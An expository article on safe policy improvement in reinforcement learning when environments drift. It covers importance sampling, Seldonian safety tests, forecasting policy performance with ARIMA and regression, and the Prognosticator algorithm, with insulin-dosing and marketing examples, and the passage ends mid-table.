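# Safe policy improvement in changing environments by forecasting future performance

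## Changing a policy safely when the environment drifts

Safe policy improvement is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that make repeated decisions and learn from numerical rewards. Its methods aim to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, while limiting the probability that the new rule turns out worse. Most of them assume a fixed environment, in which the same action in the same circumstances has the same range of consequences next month as last month. But patients, customers and machines change, so a rule that looks good on last year's records may do badly next week. Methods for drifting environments therefore forecast how well each rule will do in the period when it would run, and they keep the old rule unless the forecast favours the new one by a clear margin.

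Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body does not produce enough insulin, gives a concrete case. A doctor sets an initial rule for how much insulin the patient injects before a meal. One simple form of the rule appears in the simulations of Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019:

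dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Someone has to tune CF and CR for each patient. CF is roughly the drop in blood glucose to expect from one unit of insulin. If a patient's reading is 168 mg/dL, the target is 108 and CF is 30, the first term is two units. If the patient's body later becomes more sensitive, so that one unit lowers blood glucose by 45, the same two units bring it down to 78. Low blood glucose can cause confusion, coma and death, while high blood glucose causes damage over years.

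*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) considers whether a program should replace a doctor's first prescription when the patient's insulin sensitivity varies over time. Keeping the prescription is also risky, because the patient has changed since the doctor wrote it.

### Policies, episodes and performance

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each situation, or state, s. The doctor's formula is a policy that assigns all the probability in each state to a single dose.

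An *episode* is one complete run of decisions, and the forecasts measure time in episodes. In Chandak and colleagues' diabetes simulation, an episode is one day of 1,440 one-minute steps. Each step t yields a reward Rₜ, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, usually with later rewards discounted: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The *performance* of a policy in episode i, written ρ(π, i), is its expected return in that episode. One day's return depends partly on luck, such as what the patient ate and when. Performance averages over that luck, so a policy can be safe in the sense used here and still have low returns on some days.

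A *nonstationary decision process* is a sequence of decision problems, one per episode. Rewards or transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another after an action) can change between episodes but not within one. Chandak and colleagues hold the rest fixed, including the sets of possible states and actions.

The decision involves three policies. The *baseline policy* is the existing, trusted one, here the doctor's prescription. The *candidate policy* is its proposed replacement. The *behaviour policy* is the one that generated the data, and it may have differed from day to day.

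### Estimating a policy that has never run

Running a candidate policy shows directly how it performs, but it exposes the patient to the risk in question. A simulator is an alternative where a good one exists. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (2015), Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh call accurate simulators for advertising notoriously hard to learn, and instead estimate the candidate's performance from old records. Estimating one policy's performance from data collected under another is called *off-policy evaluation*.

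The main tool for it is *importance sampling*, which reweights each recorded return by how much more or less likely the evaluated policy is than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions. Suppose there are two doses, A and B. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, while the candidate would pick A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A record with dose A gets the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, since the candidate would produce such records 1.6 times as often. A record with dose B gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If A gives a reward of 10 and B a reward of 5, the candidate's true average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. In the data, half the records contribute 1.6 × 10 = 16 and the other half 0.4 × 5 = 2. Their average is also 9, so the estimate is right on average even though the candidate never ran.

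With several decisions in an episode the ratios multiply. Three A's in a row have the weight 1.6³, or about 4.1, and three B's have 0.4³, or 0.064. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by this product. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, pointed out that this is wasteful: the weight on a reward should depend only on the actions up to that point, because later actions had no part in producing it. Their *per-decision* form gives each reward its own weight. In the notation used here, the estimate for episode i is

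ρ̂(π, i) = w₀R₀ + w₀w₁γR₁ + w₀w₁w₂γ²R₂ + …, with wₜ = π(Aₜ|Sₜ) / βᵢ(Aₜ|Sₜ)

where βᵢ is the behaviour policy of that episode, and Sₜ and Aₜ are the recorded state and action at step t. If every step in the three-A episode earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the ordinary estimate is 3 × 4.1, or about 12.3, and the per-decision estimate is 1.6 + 2.56 + 4.1, or about 8.3 (illustration). Both forms are unbiased, meaning that over all the episodes that might have occurred they average to the true value, which is 3. The per-decision form strays less far from it, and Theocharous and colleagues used it in most of their experiments for its lower variance.

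The estimate is still noisy. If the illustration is extended to ten steps, an episode of ten A's has a weight of about 110 and occurs about once in 1,024 episodes. Most samples of 200 episodes contain no such episode, so their averages leave out its contribution, while a sample that does contain one gives an average that is far too high. The noise also grows as the two policies become more different. If the behaviour policy had picked A with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, each A would have a weight of 4, and three A's would have a weight of 64. Precup and colleagues tested their estimators on the same two cases, evaluating an 80/20 policy with data collected by either a 50/50 or a 20/80 policy.

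Some methods shorten the product. In the 2019 diabetes experiment, for example, Thomas and colleagues drew a whole policy at random for each day and searched over the distribution they drew it from, so each day had one ratio instead of one per decision.

If the behaviour policy never gives dose B, the data contain nothing about B, and reweighting cannot make up for that. In the two-dose illustration, the candidate's estimate would be 8 instead of 9, because its occasional B's would drop out of the sum. Such an underestimate is cautious for the candidate, but for the baseline it would make it too easy for the candidate to appear better. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume *full support*, meaning that in every past episode, every action had a probability above some fixed positive number in every state. A rule that a doctor follows exactly fails this condition, so the data have to come from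 a version with some deliberate variation. The probabilities must also have been recorded at the time. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them afterwards may introduce bias and lead to more violations of the safety limit.

### The safety test in a fixed environment

The procedures for drifting environments build on one for fixed environments. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum level of performance and a probability α. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most α. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and α was 5%.

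The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the recorded episodes into a training set (a fifth of them in the 2015 paper) and a test set (the rest).
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy that has a high estimated performance and seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. On the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − α.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and leave the baseline running.

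Dividing the data avoids the *multiple comparisons problem*. Suppose an algorithm used all the data to test two bad policies and returned whichever passed. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to α, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 2α. A real search covers thousands of policies. If just 20 were bad and the tests were independent, each with a 5% error rate, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. The search would in effect select the policy whose results the noise inflates most. Data kept out of the search don't have this bias, and the algorithm tests only one policy on them. When there are only a few candidates, dividing the data is unnecessary. The 2019 diabetes algorithm, for example, tests all of its candidates on the same data and applies a stricter limit to each.

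Step 3 can use different kinds of bound, which need different amounts of data. A concentration inequality limits how far an average can stray from its true value without assuming a particular shape for the data. It gives a guarantee, but a loose one. Student's t-test is tighter, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies, is tighter still, but both rely on approximations. Thomas and colleagues called algorithms that use such bounds "semi-safe". On a standard test problem in which a car must climb out of a valley, the version with the concentration inequality could improve the policy safely with 900 episodes, and the bootstrap version with as few as 50. Wrong acceptances stayed under 0.6% there with every type of bound, and none occurred in a small grid problem or in a simulation built from a large company's marketing data. These results are from 2015,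 and none of the test problems drifted.

The limit α applies to each update separately. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the original statement about repeated use to say that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over n updates is at most nα, or 1 if nα exceeds 1. Ten updates at 5% each could carry a risk of up to 50%.

The *Science* paper turned the same idea into a general recipe, the *Seldonian* framework, with a name taken from Hari Seldon, a character of Isaac Asimov's. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability. The designer must then build an algorithm alg that satisfies

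Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

where D is the data. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which g is the baseline's performance minus that of the chosen policy. The probability in the formula refers to the data. Once the algorithm has returned a particular policy, that policy is either acceptable or not. The condition means that if one could collect many complete data sets and run the algorithm on each, no more than about a fraction α of the runs would end in an unacceptable policy. Algorithms that meet the condition only approximately, because they use a t-test or a bootstrap, go by the name quasi-Seldonian.

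In the diabetes experiment, the user required that low blood sugar not become more prevalent than under the initial policy. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never violated this requirement in 200 simulated trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A conventional algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. It could only estimate the objective that included this penalty, and it did not check whether the estimate was reliable. Thomas and colleagues did not intend either algorithm for direct clinical use.

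### The target when the environment drifts

All of this assumes that the test data come from the same environment in which the candidate will run. The 2015 paper states that the guarantee is only approximate where this assumption does not hold exactly, and the approximation can be poor. In a simulated recommendation system, Chandak and colleagues ran a safety test that ignored drift, with a tolerated failure rate of 5%. Its actual failure rate was 0% without drift and 19.8% at the slowest rate of drift they tried. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because an average over all past episodes lags behind a trend.

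Chandak and colleagues restate the target so that it refers to the future. Let k be the last finished episode, δ the number of episodes ahead at which the new policy matters, and π₀ the baseline. The algorithm should satisfy

Pr( ρ(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ ρ(π₀, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

The condition requires that, with probability at least 1 − α (the paper's *safety level*), the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline in future episode k + δ. It does not cover the episodes before or after that one.

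The condition compares a candidate's future performance with the baseline's at the same episode. If, for illustration, the baseline performs at 10 today and will fall to 7 by episode k + δ, a candidate that will perform at 8 satisfies the condition, although the patient ends up worse off than today. If the baseline will instead rise to 12, a candidate that will perform at 11 violates the condition, although it beats today's figure. A fixed minimum such as the one in the 2015 procedure would give the wrong answer in both cases. Despite the baseline's long record, its future performance is as unknown as the candidate's, so an algorithm has to forecast both. Chandak and colleagues accept a candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast lies above the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound may fail with probability α/2, which keeps the combined risk within α. This test is harder to pass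 than a comparison with a fixed number because both forecasts are uncertain. An algorithm that never changed the policy would always satisfy the condition, so a useful one also has to find improvements.

No algorithm can do so if the environment may change in any way, because past records would then put no limits on future performance. Every method therefore has to restrict the kind of change, and these restrictions, formalized later, differ between methods. Under *smooth* change, performance moves a little from one episode to the next, as when a robot's battery slowly loses capacity. Under *seasonal* change, performance follows a cycle, like a shopper's interests over the year, so records from the same season last year may be more useful for prediction than last week's. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) is among the more recent work on evaluating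 policies for a future period. Under *abrupt* change, performance jumps at a single episode, for instance when the robot is damaged or gets new sensors, and the earlier trend is a poor predictor of later performance. *Policy-caused* change comes from the system's own past actions. For example, repeated episodes of moderately low blood sugar impair a patient's ability to notice the next one, so if a dosing rule allows them, the next rule has to treat a patient whose condition has changed.

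## Predicting sales from three years of marketing logs

The usual forecast of a policy's performance in the next episode is the average of its estimates from all past episodes. When performance follows a trend, the average lags behind it, so it underestimates policies that are improving and overestimates those that are declining. Suppose a website's orders per visit start at 0.010 and rise by 0.00002 a day. After 100 days the average is 0.011, while the next day's true figure is 0.012. After 1,000 days the average is 0.020 and the true figure is 0.030. When the trend is linear, the average equals the value at the middle of the record, so the gap is half of the total change so far and widens as the record gets longer.

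Giving recent episodes more weight shortens the lag but doesn't remove it. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the forecast can't exceed the highest past estimate, even though a rising trend soon will. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that if one policy's estimates are climbing but have been lower than another's in every past episode, no set of non-negative weights can produce a forecast in which it overtakes the other. A fitted trend line can, because it gives the oldest episodes negative weights.

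### From past estimates to a forecast

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, proposed to treat off-policy evaluation under drift as a problem of time-series prediction. They described the idea as obvious in retrospect. Their algorithm needs the recorded episodes, the behaviour policy of each episode, the policy to evaluate and any standard forecasting method. It has four steps:

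1. For each past episode i, compute an estimate ρ̂(π, i) of how the evaluated policy π would have performed in that episode.
2. Put the estimates in order of time. The result is the policy's *performance series*.
3. Fit a time-series model to the series.
4. Return the model's prediction for the next episode, k + 1.

Step 1 can use any off-policy estimator, and the experiments used ordinary importance sampling. The forecaster works only with the sequence of estimates for each policy, and the procedure does not model customers or how their tastes change. Each policy has its own sequence because the same change in taste can help one policy and hurt another.

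The algorithm makes no assumption about the kind of drift, and Thomas and colleagues did not prove that it works. They noted that the problem ranges from trivial, as when a small environment changes slowly, to intractable, as when each episode's environment is drawn anew at random from a wide range.

### Evidence of drift in sales

To see how much drift occurs in practice, Thomas and colleagues collected three years of data from the website of one customer of Adobe, which sells marketing software. They treated each visitor as an episode and the promotions to display as the actions, and they measured performance in orders per visit. Marketing systems more often count clicks, but a click without a sale has no value in itself.

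This check used the behaviour policy itself, so every importance weight was 1 and the series was the recorded sales. Orders per visit rose considerably over the three years. A t-test comparing the first 500 days with the second 500 gave p < 0.005, so a difference at least this large would occur less than once in 200 times if the true averages were equal.

The p-value probably overstates the evidence somewhat, because the t-test treats observations as independent, while sales on neighbouring days tend to be similar. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Thomas and colleagues do not report whether the company kept the same policy for all three years. If it improved its targeting during that time, part of the rise would come from the policy and not from the environment.

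Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, found a different pattern in data from the website of a hotel and entertainment company, where they evaluated a newly generated policy on about 300,000 episodes. Within several days, the policy's estimated click rate fell from 10% to nearly zero and then climbed back to near its starting level. A t-test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave p = 1.6 × 10⁻³³. A straight line would fit this series badly, so a forecasting model for such data has to capture reversals as well as steady trends.

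### Autocorrelation and ARIMA

Before forecasting, it makes sense to check whether a series has any pattern over time. *Autocorrelation* measures how strongly values resemble those a fixed number of periods later. For a series X with mean μ, the autocorrelation at lag h is

ACFₕ = E[(Xₜ₊ₕ − μ)(Xₜ − μ)] / E[(Xₜ − μ)²]

If the series is noise around a fixed level, today's value doesn't help predict tomorrow's, and the autocorrelation is near zero at every lag above 0. If the series has a trend, its early values all lie on one side of the mean and its late values on the other. Neighbouring values are then usually on the same side, as are many values further apart, so the autocorrelation falls slowly as the lag grows. Thomas and colleagues plotted the autocorrelation with two lines marking the range expected from chance alone, and took values outside the lines as a sign of drift.

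For the forecasts they used ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, a standard family of time-series models. A simple member of the family describes the change from one period to the next, Δₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁, as

Δₜ₊₁ = c + φΔₜ + θeₜ + eₜ₊₁

The constant c is a steady trend. The autoregressive term φΔₜ carries part of the latest change forward. The error eₜ is the part of the latest change that the model failed to predict, and θ is the fraction of it that persists. This error term is the "moving average" in the model's name, and it has little to do with smoothing a curve. "Integrated" means that the model predicts changes and adds them to the last value. The forecast leaves out the next error eₜ₊₁ because it is unknown and zero on average.

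The illustrative series 10, 12, 11, 13, 14 has an average of 12 and an average change of 1. A model with c = 1 and no other terms therefore predicts that the next value is 14 + 1 = 15.

Thomas and colleagues fitted the models with a package for the statistics language R. Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* outlines the package's automatic procedure. Statistical tests determine how many times to difference the data, and a score that rewards fit and penalises extra terms determines how many autoregressive and moving-average terms to include. If the procedure finds no drift or pattern, it can select a model with only a constant level. The forecast is then the plain average, so the method need not lose much when the environment is stable.

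### Forecasting against averaging

Thomas and colleagues predicted every value in each series from the earlier ones and compared the prediction with the estimate that came next. They measured the error as the *root mean squared error*, which is the square root of the average squared error.

Their simulated test used the valley-climbing car task from the 2015 experiments. To simulate wear, they multiplied the car's acceleration in episode i of 20,000 by 1 − (i/36,000)², so it had lost about 31% by the end. The data came from a nearly random behaviour policy. The evaluated policy was mediocre, and its estimated return fell from about −400 to about −650. Averaging had an error of 68.2, compared with 17.2 for ARIMA. Lag can account for nearly all of averaging's error. As an illustration, if the return had fallen along the same curve as the acceleration, an average of perfect, noise-free estimates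 would still have had an error of about 75.

The other tests used data from company websites. The table includes the hotel data. Theocharous and colleagues applied the same algorithm to that data three years later.

| Data | Points in the series | ARIMA error | Averaging error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with simulated wear | Every 100 episodes | 17.2 | 68.2 | 75% |
| First marketing set, strong drift | Daily scale, three years | 0.00334 | 0.006811 | 51% |
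| Second marketing set, mild drift | Daily scale, three years | 0.000248 | 0.00029 | 14% |
| Third marketing set, little drift | Hourly | 0.012 | 0.012 | None |
| Hotel website | Hourly | 0.025 | 0.036 | 31% |

Forecasting helps more where the drift is stronger, as expected if lag causes the error. Thomas and colleagues concluded that drift appeared to be the main source of error in standard evaluations of marketing policies. The first marketing dataset fits that conclusion, since forecasting removed about 76% of the mean squared error there. On the second dataset it removed only 27%, and the remaining error could be noise or drift that ARIMA missed.

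The third set is a weak test of whether forecasting does harm in a stable environment. Its plot shows click rates over about 200 hours, not orders over years. According to one passage in the paper, forecasting has lower errors on all three marketing sets, but the two errors reported for this set are equal.

### Noisy and overlapping targets

Nobody knows a policy's true performance on a real website, so Thomas and colleagues measured each forecast against the next estimate. Because these estimates are noisy, even a perfect forecaster would have had an error above zero. They acknowledged this and argued that the comparison is still fair, since the noise affects all methods about equally.

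If the noise in the target is independent of the forecast, it adds the same amount to both mean squared errors and makes the methods look more similar than they are. As an illustration, if the noise in the second marketing set had a standard deviation of 0.0002, subtracting its variance from both mean squared errors would leave root mean squared errors of about 0.00015 for ARIMA and 0.00021 for averaging. ARIMA's error would then be 30% lower than averaging's, instead of 14%. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) avoids this problem by computing the true performance in simulation.

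The argument fails, however, if the forecast and its target share noise, and on two of the marketing sets they may. Each visit either ends in an order or doesn't, so the raw estimates vary too much to plot. Thomas and colleagues smoothed them, and they describe the target as a moving average of the estimates over a small time interval. The forecaster's input was the earlier part of the same smoothed curve. If the averaging window is 30 days wide and moves forward one day at a time, today's value and tomorrow's share 29 of their 30 days, so the forecaster's input already includes most of the data used to compute tomorrow's value.

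The effect can be large enough to make a forecaster look better even when it has learned nothing about the policy. For illustration, suppose the daily estimates are pure noise around a fixed level, with a standard deviation of 1. After smoothing over 30 days, the curve still varies around that level with a standard deviation of 0.18. The long-run average is the best possible estimate of true performance here, yet its error against the smoothed curve is 0.18. A forecaster that repeats the last smoothed value has an error of 0.047, or 74% less, because each new window adds one day and drops one.

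Overlap would also distort the autocorrelation check. According to TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)*, smoothing pure noise over a window of w points produces an autocorrelation that falls in a straight line with the lag h, as 1 − h/w. With a 30-day window, it is 0.97 at a lag of one day and still 0.5 at fifteen days, a decline so slow that it looks like drift on a plot.

The points in the car and hotel series don't overlap. Each point in the car series covers 100 episodes, so 20,000 episodes form 200 blocks, and Theocharous and colleagues sorted the hotel data into separate one-hour bins. For the first and second marketing sets, the 2017 paper doesn't give the window's width or the step by which it moved, so part of the reported gains of 51% and 14% could come from days shared between windows. That makes the hotel result, a 31% gain, the best evidence from a real website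 that forecasting beats averaging.

Averaging the entire past is also an easy method to beat. The experiments did not include forecasts that repeat the last value or average the last few weeks, either of which would have reduced the lag without predicting a trend. They also left out exponential smoothing, which gives older observations less weight. The textbook chapter *ARIMA models* reports that exponential smoothing regularly beat ARIMA in large forecasting competitions. On the hotel data, where clicks fell and then recovered, much of ARIMA's advantage may have come from staying close to the latest values. The results are good evidence against averaging the whole record, but they don't show how much extrapolating a trend helps.

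### From a forecast to a decision

A company choosing between two policies needs to know how uncertain each forecast is. Suppose the forecasts are 0.031 orders per visit for the candidate and 0.030 for the baseline. The difference is 0.001, but the reported forecast error on the first marketing set was more than three times that. Some of that error may have been noise in the target. The 2017 algorithm returns a single number with no confidence bound, and the paper gives no rule for accepting or rejecting a policy.

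The experiments also predicted only the next point in each series, which for the websites was an hour or a day ahead. A company that changes its policy once a month needs a forecast for the whole month, and errors in an estimated trend grow the further ahead it is extended.

Theocharous and colleagues considered whether high-confidence tests for fixed environments could be extended to drifting ones. This would require a time-series forecast with a guaranteed level of confidence, which they called infeasible in complete generality. They left open the question of what conditions on the drift would make it possible. In 2020, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues proposed one such condition, on the shape of each policy's performance over time, and used it to put an interval around the forecast.

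## Choosing a policy by its forecast return: the Prognosticator algorithm

The 2017 algorithm forecasts the performance of a proposed policy. Finding a policy worth proposing is harder because most policies have adjustable settings, such as CF and CR in the insulin formula, and there are too many combinations to forecast each one separately. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak and colleagues introduced Prognosticator, an algorithm that searches for the settings with the highest forecast.

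### The forecast as a weighted sum

Prognosticator replaces ARIMA with least-squares regression, which fits a curve to the performance series. The curve is a combination of a few chosen functions of time. For a straight line these are the episode number and the constant 1, which form the row φ(i) = (i, 1). Let Φ be the matrix with rows φ(1) to φ(k), and let Y be the column of past estimates ρ̂(π, 1) to ρ̂(π, k). A curve with coefficients b has the values Φb in the past episodes. Its squared distance from the estimates, ‖Y − Φb‖², is smallest where ΦᵀΦb = ΦᵀY, so b = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY. Extending the curve by one episode gives the forecast:

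ρ̂(π, k + 1) = φ(k + 1)b = φ(k + 1)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

The part before Y depends only on the episode numbers, so it gives the same row of weights c₁ to cₖ for every policy. The forecast is the weighted sum c₁ρ̂(π, 1) + … + cₖρ̂(π, k).

For a straight line fitted to five episodes, the rows of ΦᵀΦ are (55, 15) and (15, 5), and the weights for forecasting episode 6 are cᵢ = 0.3i − 0.7. As an illustration, the table applies these weights to two policies.

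| | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Average | Forecast for ep. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | |
| Declining policy | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Steady policy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The declining policy has the higher average return but the lower forecast. The weights add up to 1 because the functions include a constant, so the forecast for a policy with a steady return equals that return.

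The old episodes have negative weights because raising an early estimate tilts the fitted line downward, which lowers the forecast. If the declining policy's first estimate were 11 instead of 10, the forecast would drop from 5 to 4.6. Of two policies with the same recent results, the one that did worse long ago gets the higher forecast because it has improved more.

Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If the five estimates have independent noise of equal variance, the variance of the line's forecast is that variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.1. For the plain average, the factor is 0.2. With a noise variance of 1, the average has a far larger mean squared error for the declining policy (9.2 against 1.1) because its expected value is off by 3. For the steady policy, the average has the smaller error (0.2 against 1.1). More episodes reduce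 both variances, but the line's stays more than four times the average's. When the number of episodes k is large, the variances are about 4/k for the line and 1/k for the average. Forecasting episode 10 from the same five estimates raises the line's variance to 5.1.

Few real trends are straight, so in their main experiments Chandak and colleagues fitted trends with a constant plus two, four or six cosine waves. The resulting weights alternate in sign along the record. In a separate comparison on their recommendation task, cosine and polynomial curves both worked well, while a straight line did poorly.

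### Searching for the best forecast

Let θ stand for the policy's settings. Prognosticator improves them by gradient ascent: it calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the forecast, moves the settings a short way in the direction that raises it, and repeats. By the chain rule, the gradient is

dρ̂(θ, k + 1)/dθ = Σᵢ cᵢ × dρ̂(θ, i)/dθ

The first factor, cᵢ, is how much the forecast changes when the estimate for episode i changes. The second is how much that estimate changes when the policy changes. For the per-decision importance sampling estimate it equals

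dρ̂(θ, i)/dθ = Σₜ [∂ log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)/∂θ] × [Σ over l ≥ t of w₀w₁…wₗγˡRₗ]

The first bracket is the direction in which to change the settings so that the recorded action becomes more likely. The second is the reweighted reward from that step to the end of the episode. A rewarding action in a recent episode therefore pushes the policy towards that action, but in an old episode with a negative weight it pushes the policy away.

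To illustrate the effect, suppose a policy has one setting, p, the probability of choosing action A over action B. A would have earned 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the five episodes, and B would have earned 7 each time. Without noise, raising p changes the five estimates at rates of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The sum of these rates, multiplied by the trend weights, is −2, so the algorithm lowers p. Equal weights of 0.2 would give +1, and the search would raise p even though A's returns are falling.

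The full procedure alternates between acting and searching:

1. Run the current policy for δ episodes. Record the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each action taken.
2. Estimate how the current settings would have performed in every past episode.
3. Fit the curve and average its forecasts over the next δ episodes, during which the updated policy will run.
4. Move the settings in the direction that raises this average plus λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are.
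5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (10 to 30 times δ in the experiments), then return to step 1.

The entropy term keeps the policy trying different actions, so the algorithm can detect when an abandoned action has become good again. This randomness also keeps the importance weights moderate in later rounds. Chandak and colleagues found the algorithm particularly sensitive to λ, the weight on the entropy term. The policy adapts slowly if λ is too high. If λ is too low, the policy overfits the forecast and becomes nearly deterministic, which makes the next estimates noisier. They chose λ by trial and error and left automatic tuning to future work.

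### Reducing the noise

Each past episode supplies only one trajectory, so the performance series is very noisy. As an illustration, suppose a candidate policy always picks dose A, for a reward of 10, and the behaviour policy picked A or B with equal probability. The candidate's estimated performance is 20 in episodes with A and 0 in episodes with B. If the record is A, B, B, A, B, the series is 20, 0, 0, 20, 0, and the straight-line forecast is 2, although the candidate's true performance is 10.

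The first version, Pro-OLS, uses ordinary least squares. A second version, Pro-WLS, fits the curve to the raw returns and weights each squared error by the importance ratio of the whole episode. In the example, the three episodes with a B have a ratio of zero, so they don't affect the fit. The other two both have a return of 10, so the forecast is 10. This weighting generally lowers variance but introduces some bias.

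If the environment is stationary, the Pro-OLS forecast is unbiased, and both forecasts converge to the true performance as data accumulate. The proofs assume that the estimates from different episodes are independent. Prognosticator's own updates violate this assumption, because each behaviour policy depends on earlier data. Chandak and colleagues expect the results to hold anyway but have not proved it. An unbiased forecast can still be noisier than an average of past estimates, so they go too far in concluding that there is little reason not to use the method when an environment might be drifting.

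### Tests in three simulated domains

The experiments compared Pro-OLS and Pro-WLS with two ways of adapting online. ONPG updates the policy using only the latest episodes and discards the rest. FTRL-PG maximises performance over all past and current episodes equally. The three domains were:

- A recommender system with five items, whose rewards rise and fall in seasonal cycles.
- A goal-reaching task on a plane, in which an agent has at most 15 moves to reach a slowly moving target.
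- The diabetes simulator, with body parameters such as insulin sensitivity oscillating between two known configurations.

Chandak and colleagues tested the algorithms in each domain at several speeds of drift, where speed 0 is a stationary environment. They measured *regret*, the total shortfall from the best achievable performance, which is known only in the recommender system. In the other two domains, they instead used the highest return that any tested algorithm obtained in each episode, so those scores rank the algorithms but don't measure how close any of them came to the optimum.

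Chandak and colleagues report regret at each speed only in charts. At speed 0, FTRL-PG did best in the recommender system, where all methods performed about equally well, and in the goal task, as one would expect when old data are as relevant as new data. As drift became faster, both online methods deteriorated quickly, while the two forecasting versions deteriorated less. In the diabetes simulator, Pro-OLS did no better than FTRL-PG because continuous doses make importance sampling very noisy. At every speed in that simulator, Pro-WLS performed well and ONPG performed poorly.

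These results come from favourable tuning. For each algorithm in each domain, Chandak and colleagues tried 2,000 random combinations of learning rate, λ and other settings, with 30 trials per combination (10 for diabetes), and reported the best. The comparison is fair between algorithms, but a hospital or shop can't test thousands of settings on the same future to find the right λ.

*Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (2021) compared Prognosticator with a new method that learns a direct mapping from time to policy settings, and with a policy that stays fixed between regular retrainings. Prognosticator did worse than the fixed policy at deciding how much water to release from a dam each day. Under three patterns of inflow, the fixed policy had average returns of −2.2, −1.5 and −3.2 (in thousands), compared with −2.6, −5.2 and −3.8 for Pro-OLS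 and −5.5, −8.5 and −8.4 for Pro-WLS. There were only three runs per pattern, and the results varied widely between runs. The task also has no episodes and drifts at every step, which Prognosticator was not designed for. Still, a fixed policy was good enough for the dam, and in such a case a forecast adds noise and has little lag to remove. In currency trading over 2017–2020, with algorithm settings chosen on data from 2009–2012, both versions of Prognosticator did better than the new method.

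### Good averages and safety

None of these experiments measured how often a new policy was worse than the one it replaced. An average can hide such failures. For example, if a new policy beats the baseline by 2 in nine runs out of ten and falls short by 5 in the tenth, its average gain is 1.3, but its failure rate is 10%, twice what a 95% safety level permits. A small number of trials can also miss the problem, since an algorithm that fails 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure.

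As in a fixed environment, a search tends to select policies whose estimated performance is too high because of noise, and extrapolating a trend makes this error larger. Suppose 20 policies all have a true performance of 7, and each has five noisy estimates with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent between policies, the highest of the 20 straight-line forecasts will be about 9 on average, while the highest plain average will be about 7.8. In a real search, the noise is not independent because all the estimates come from the same episodes.

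Prognosticator deploys whatever policy its search produces, because it has no baseline to fall back on and doesn't test the policy on separate data. A safe version needs a baseline, a test and an interval around each forecast. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues computed these intervals with a resampling method called the wild bootstrap.

### Forecasting the environment itself

Prognosticator reduces all change to one series per policy and does not model what is changing. It can therefore handle environments too complex to model, if the records include action probabilities and past policies tried every action. The alternative is to forecast the environment and then look for a policy that does well in that forecast.

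Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a framework called ProST. They assume that a parameter fully describes the drift and the system observes a noisy reading of it at the end of each episode. For insulin dosing, this could be a daily measurement of the patient's insulin sensitivity. They consider the observation requirement mild because other methods can estimate a hidden parameter from data. In ProST-G, the version for large problems, ARIMA forecasts the parameter's next value, and neural networks predict the rewards and transitions for that value. A standard learning algorithm then trains a policy on simulated episodes from the predicted environment. ProST needs no importance weights because the simulation can score any policy, but errors in the learned model carry over into the policy.

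The experiments tested ProST-G on three simulated bodies that learn to move. The drift parameter multiplied the reward for forward motion, so a change of sign reversed the desired direction. The parameter followed either a sine wave at one of five speeds or one of two real data series, A and B. MBPO, a comparison method, also learns a model of the environment but doesn't forecast. The table shows average returns over the last ten episodes of training for some of the settings.

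| Task and drift | Pro-OLS | MBPO | ProST-G |
|---|---|---|---|
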